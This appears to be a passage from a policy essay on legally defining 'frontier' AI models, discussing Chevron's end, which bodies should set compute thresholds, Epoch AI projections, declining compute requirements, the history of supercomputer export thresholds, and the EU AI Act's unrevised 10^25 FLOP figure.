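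Agencies now have less freedom to interpret a statute that is merely unclear. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The US Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still consider an agency's interpretation, but they must decide for themselves which reading is best. They still defer to agencies on policy choices and findings of fact. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Court also told judges to respect statutes that expressly let an agency define a term, or that leave it flexibility with words such as "appropriate". The decision left open how courts should police such delegations, according to *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026).

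An older dispute over the term "small electric motor" shows why this matters. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued efficiency standards for small electric motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. According to Justia's *National Electrical Manufacturers Assoc. v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2011), the manufacturers' association argued that the statutory definition clearly excluded all motors above 1 horsepower. The definition, which the department reproduces on its website, doesn't mention horsepower. It covers a type of general-purpose motor built in a "two-digit frame series", which refers to the motor's dimensions, under a standard the association itself published in 1987.

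In *Nat'l Elec. Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States Dep't of Energy*, the Fourth Circuit rejected the association's argument about its own standard and upheld the rule by two votes to one. *Chevron* was still in force, so the department could win by showing that the statute was ambiguous and that the department's reading was reasonable. A court today might agree with the department, but only if it thought that reading was the best one. Congress could have prevented the dispute by stating a maximum horsepower or by expressly letting the department set one.

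Arbitrary numbers are especially vulnerable under the new rule. Suppose Congress imposed duties on "highly capable" models without saying who should define the phrase, and an agency set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A court would have to ask whether this was the best reading of "highly capable", and no number is. If the statute instead covered models above "a level of compute that the Secretary shall set", the court would ask whether the Secretary had stayed within the limits of that power and given adequate reasons. American courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", but a number isn't arbitrary in this legal sense if the agency explains why it falls within a reasonable range.

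Two other doctrines limit delegation. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe this as a lenient test that the Supreme Court might tighten, but the Court applied it again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) and upheld the delegation. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining "frontier AI" could be such a matter in some contexts. The FRONTIER Act would probably pass both tests, because it expressly directs an official to set the thresholds and ties them to catastrophic risk.

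### Comparing the bodies that could decide

| Body | Legitimacy | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strongest, because voters can remove its members | Broad, with help from staff and witnesses | Usually slow |
| Agency | Depends on the power the legislature gave it | Specialist staff | Often one to four years for a binding US rule |
| Court | Independent, but bound by the text | Law, with technical evidence from the parties | Often years, and only after someone sues |
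| Standards body | Little of its own, and often has industry members | Strongest on measurement | Varies, and a standard binds nobody until a law adopts it |

US agencies can take years to make a rule. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates from six months to more than four years, with averages of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. The European Commission produced its guidelines much faster, opening a consultation in April 2025 and publishing them in July, but they aren't binding.

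Courts are poorly placed to choose a number because they usually hear one dispute at a time, often long after people needed an answer. In the bumblebee case, nearly four years passed between the petition to protect the bees and the final order. Courts are better at checking whether another body has exceeded its powers, since they don't answer to that body and have to give reasons.

A legislature should decide how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the public values safety and innovation. An agency can then choose the threshold that comes closest to the legislature's aim. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests this approach when it recommends combining a broad statutory definition with a more detailed regulatory one. Standards bodies should decide only questions of measurement.

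Giving a standards body more power than this can be risky. A federal agency that adopts a standard has to name a particular version, but Congress can adopt future versions in advance. It did so in its definition of "drug", which relies partly on a reference work called the United States Pharmacopoeia. If Congress did the same with an industry standard for "frontier model", AI companies on the committee that writes the standard could vote to change which of them the law covered.

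### Whether the choice needs a defence

One could object that if no fact makes 10^25 the correct number, then whoever has the authority can choose it, and the choice needs no further defense.

Authority alone is almost enough to justify the rule that tells drivers which side of the road to use, because either side works equally well as long as everyone uses the same one. Compute thresholds are a little like this, because companies benefit when several states choose the same figure. But the choice also determines which dangerous models fall outside the rules and which harmless ones are burdened by them, so some figures are much worse than others, even if a body with the authority to set them has made them binding.

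California's definition of fish is clearly binding, and the appeal court decided only what it covers, not whether the legislature should protect insects by calling them fish. The federal Endangered Species Act covers "any member of the animal kingdom", which is much easier to understand. In 1984 state officials defended California's wording on practical grounds, explaining that if the state's own Act named invertebrates separately, the legislature would have to add the word throughout the rest of the code for consistency. Those changes would probably have been less work than the lawsuit.

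The European Commission's figure of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models is one example of how to defend a number. The Commission started from the recital about models with a billion parameters and estimated how much compute developers typically use to train one on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The Commission raised the figure after its consultation because universities and non-profit groups had carried out some of its example smaller training runs only for research.

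Because the Commission published this reasoning, people can argue with it. The Act applies to models that providers put on the market, so it makes sense to set aside models that only researchers use. But the definition of a general-purpose model depends on what the model can do, and a university's model can be as versatile as a company's. A critic could therefore accept the Commission's authority to set the figure and still argue that its reason for raising the figure was poor.

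## Keeping a definition accurate as technology changes

Even a well-chosen compute threshold can become inaccurate within a few years if it stays fixed, for two reasons. Developers use more compute for ordinary models, so the threshold starts to cover models that nobody is worried about. They also learn to produce the same abilities with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below it. Raising the threshold corrects the first error but makes the second worse, and lowering it does the reverse.

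### Ordinary models grow past the threshold

When the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of models had reached it. Fourteen months later xAI released Grok-3, which took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or 46 times the threshold. Epoch's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Epoch thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but can't rule them out. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP on the list, and Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

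The counts are rough because many developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch often has to estimate it from a model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimated at 3.6 × 10^25, would still be above the EU's threshold after an error of that size, but Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, might not be.

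Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above a threshold from trends in spending, chip performance and new model releases. If the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, about 10 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms.

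These totals depend on what counts as a model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the developer made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might define each release as a separate model. The projections also leave out models that Epoch doesn't consider notable, which matters more for lower thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, and considered only 156 of them notable.

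*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch's data with a different method and forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It also considers a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. About 14 to 16 new models would meet that threshold each year from 2025 to 2028. An agency with a fixed number of staff could plan for that workload, whereas a fixed threshold would give it more work every year.

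### Dangerous models need less compute

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of g^t. Setting g^t equal to 10 gives the time in which it falls tenfold:

t = ln 10 / ln g

The table applies this to an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP.

| g | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
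| 1.8 | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 | 1.4 years | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The value of g, the factor by which the compute needed for an ability falls each year, is uncertain. Epoch AI puts existing estimates between 1.8 and 5.3. If g is 1.8, a developer who reproduced the ability after three years would still use more compute than the EU's threshold, but if g is 5.3, the developer would use only about one-fifteenth of the threshold. These estimates also usually describe general performance, such as how well a model predicts text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

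### What happened to the supercomputer threshold

The United States faced this problem with the export controls it placed on fast computers in the early 1990s, partly to stop other countries from using them to design nuclear weapons. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and counted anything above 195 as a supercomputer. In 1994 they raised the figure to 1,500. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. By 2002 the notification threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a hundred times higher.

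The revisions still lagged behind the products. For the first few years, an increase in the notification level took effect only after Congress had 180 days to consider it. In 1999 Apple mocked the rules in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding a new desktop Mac, because the machine was fast enough to count as a weapon.

Eventually MTOPS itself stopped working as a measure, because it rated one machine at a time and buyers could connect many cheap computers into a cluster that did the same job. The Commerce Department replaced it with a different performance measure in 2006, and later had to raise the threshold for that one too.

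Older computers could still do harm after the thresholds rose. A 2,000-MTOPS machine was as useful for designing a weapon in 2002 as in 1998, but by 2002 too many people sold them for the controls to do much good. In a 1995 study of the policy, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had argued that such a threshold makes sense only while some important military uses need more computing power than buyers can get without restriction.

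AI laws depend less than export controls on the regulated technology being scarce, because a company can still test its small model for dangerous abilities when competitors sell similar ones. But training compute has the same weakness as MTOPS, the measure of computer speed once used in export controls, because a developer can obtain the same ability in ways that it doesn't count, such as distillation or having the model generate longer answers.

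### Six remedies

| Remedy | Example | Who has to act | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency revision | EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | Can widen or narrow |
| Yearly review | California's SB 53 | State legislature, on a department's advice | Can widen or narrow |
| Link to a past year's performance | SB 1047, May 2024 text | Nobody | Widens as training improves |
| Comparison with today's best models | "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act | Nobody | Older models drop out |
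| Expiry date | US export control law | Legislature | Ends unless renewed |
| Removal of familiar models | US rules on new chemicals | Agency | Narrows one model at a time |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess every year, from 2027, whether "frontier model" and related definitions still reflect the technology, and to recommend changes. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that a new definition would cover them, and whether outsiders could check this. These are good instructions, but only the legislature can change the definition, so it may take years to act on a recommendation.

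The May 2024 text of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much in 2024. The second test lowered the threshold as training became more efficient, without anyone having to revise the text. However, the threshold at a given time is hard to work out. By 2026, the compute needed to match the 2024 model would be about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP if g, the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, were 1.8, and 3.6 × 10^24 if g were 5.3. A developer planning to use 10^25 FLOP would be covered only if g were above about 3.2.

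To assess a new model, developers and courts would also have had to guess how well a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have performed. Epoch knows of no such model. The drafters could have avoided this by naming a real model, or a score on a published test, as the reference.

An expiry date is supposed to force legislators to review a definition. The law behind the computer export controls had one, and it lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001 without a replacement. Presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers, so the deadline didn't force a review. If an AI law lapsed without such a fallback, developers of dangerous models would be free of their duties because legislators were too busy to renew it. It would be safer to let only the definition's numerical threshold expire and require an agency to set a new one if the legislature doesn't.

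Removing models from a definition once officials know them well makes sense if the law treats "well known" and "safe" as separate findings. Under the chemicals law, a chemical already on the government's list can need review again if the Environmental Protection Agency decides that a proposed use is significantly new. An AI law could likewise exempt a familiar chatbot model from its strictest duties, then reimpose them if the developer gave the model control of laboratory equipment.

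### Whether the Commission has changed its figure

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, and the Commission's *General FAQ* uses the word "must". But the article sets no deadline. Once the Commission adopts an amendment, the European Parliament and member state governments normally have three months to object, and can extend this by another three.

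The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more developers pass the threshold, which can be a reason to raise it. The phrase "state of the art" is also a reason to raise it, since the leading models use more compute every year.

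In January 2025, France asked for an update to the EU threshold for AI models with "systemic risk" by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany had joined France in pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and the Commission planned to brief governments in September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

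The following February, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If those criteria are the ones for designating models below the threshold, the Commission was giving more attention to models the threshold wrongly covers than to models it misses.

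Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the European Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. The official text of 27 July 2026 set it at 10^25 floating-point operations. Six days later, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect, with the threshold unchanged since 2023.

A higher compute threshold would solve only part of the problem. *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by February 2025 officials were already looking for other ways to identify risky models, because reinforcement learning and more efficient training had made compute less informative.

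### When a dangerous model is no longer among the best

A relative definition compares each model with others, so the models it covers change as newer ones improve. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. An earlier version used the top five, which shows that even a relative definition contains a number that someone has to choose and may want to revise. Epoch fixes a model's status at release, but under a law that compared models again each year, older models would lose that status once enough newer ones overtook them.

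The invented example below compares two thresholds in 2028. One is fixed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. The two were equal in 2026, when the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With growth of 4.6-fold a year, the relative threshold reaches about 10^27 FLOP by 2028.

| Invented model | Training compute | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
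|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 2026, can help with a biological attack | 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| B, from 2028, harmless | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| C, from 2028, has the same dangerous ability as A | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |

The relative threshold no longer covers model A because better models exist, even though A can still do everything it could in 2026. The fixed threshold still covers A, but it also covers model B, which is harmless. Neither threshold covers model C, whose developer needed only a ninth of A's compute because the compute required fell by a factor of three each year for two years (g = 3). A fixed test for the dangerous ability would classify all three models correctly if it worked, but only after they had been trained.

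The existence of better models is a reason to exempt A only if attackers can use those models. If the law requires strong safeguards on the newest models and none on A, then A becomes the attackers' best choice. A better argument for exempting A is that defenders improve as well. An AI system that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once companies have used newer systems to find and repair the same flaws. This could justify exempting an old model from a rule about cyberattacks, if officials checked that the repairs had happened. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because the release of a better model doesn't make people immune to a disease.

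Hacker and colleagues' objection to the EU's relative standard applies to model A. Its developer could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to newer models that are far more capable. The Commission would then have to designate A on the basis of its impact to keep it in the category.

### Adaptability against legal certainty

The more easily a definition changes, the harder it is for a company to plan. Developers reserve chips and money months before a large training run, so a threshold that changes partway through can impose duties on a project that the law didn't cover when it began. Planning is even harder when a definition depends on competitors, since a company can't know how much compute its rivals are using in secret. Outside estimates wouldn't solve this problem, because even Epoch AI's most reliable category of estimates may be wrong by a factor of three, and its speculative ones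 by a factor of thirty.

A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by setting a threshold each January, such as a tenth of the largest training run that developers had reported to it, for all runs started that year. Companies would then know the threshold when they began training. The regulator would need confidential reports from developers, and any dangerous models that dropped out of the definition would still need a separate rule.

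Legislators could also write a schedule into the law. Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 operations and falls threefold a year to follow improvements in training efficiency. If efficiency actually improves 1.8-fold a year, the threshold will be 4.6 times too low after three years. If it improves 5.3-fold a year, the threshold will be 5.5 times too high. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would be between 5.8 and 149 times too high. By this measure, the schedule is more accurate than a fixed threshold whenever the true rate is above √3, or about 1.7, which is just below the range of published estimates. A schedule also gives companies years of notice. However, a falling threshold covers more models each year and would soon include many harmless ones, so it is better suited to deciding who must run a test than who needs a licence.

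Certainty also matters more when officials lower a threshold than when they raise it, because companies need time to comply with new duties. Few will complain about short notice when they are released from duties. When the EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the EU gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. Such a transition period works if the developer still controls the model. But developers can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, so a later change in the definition will come too late for those copies.
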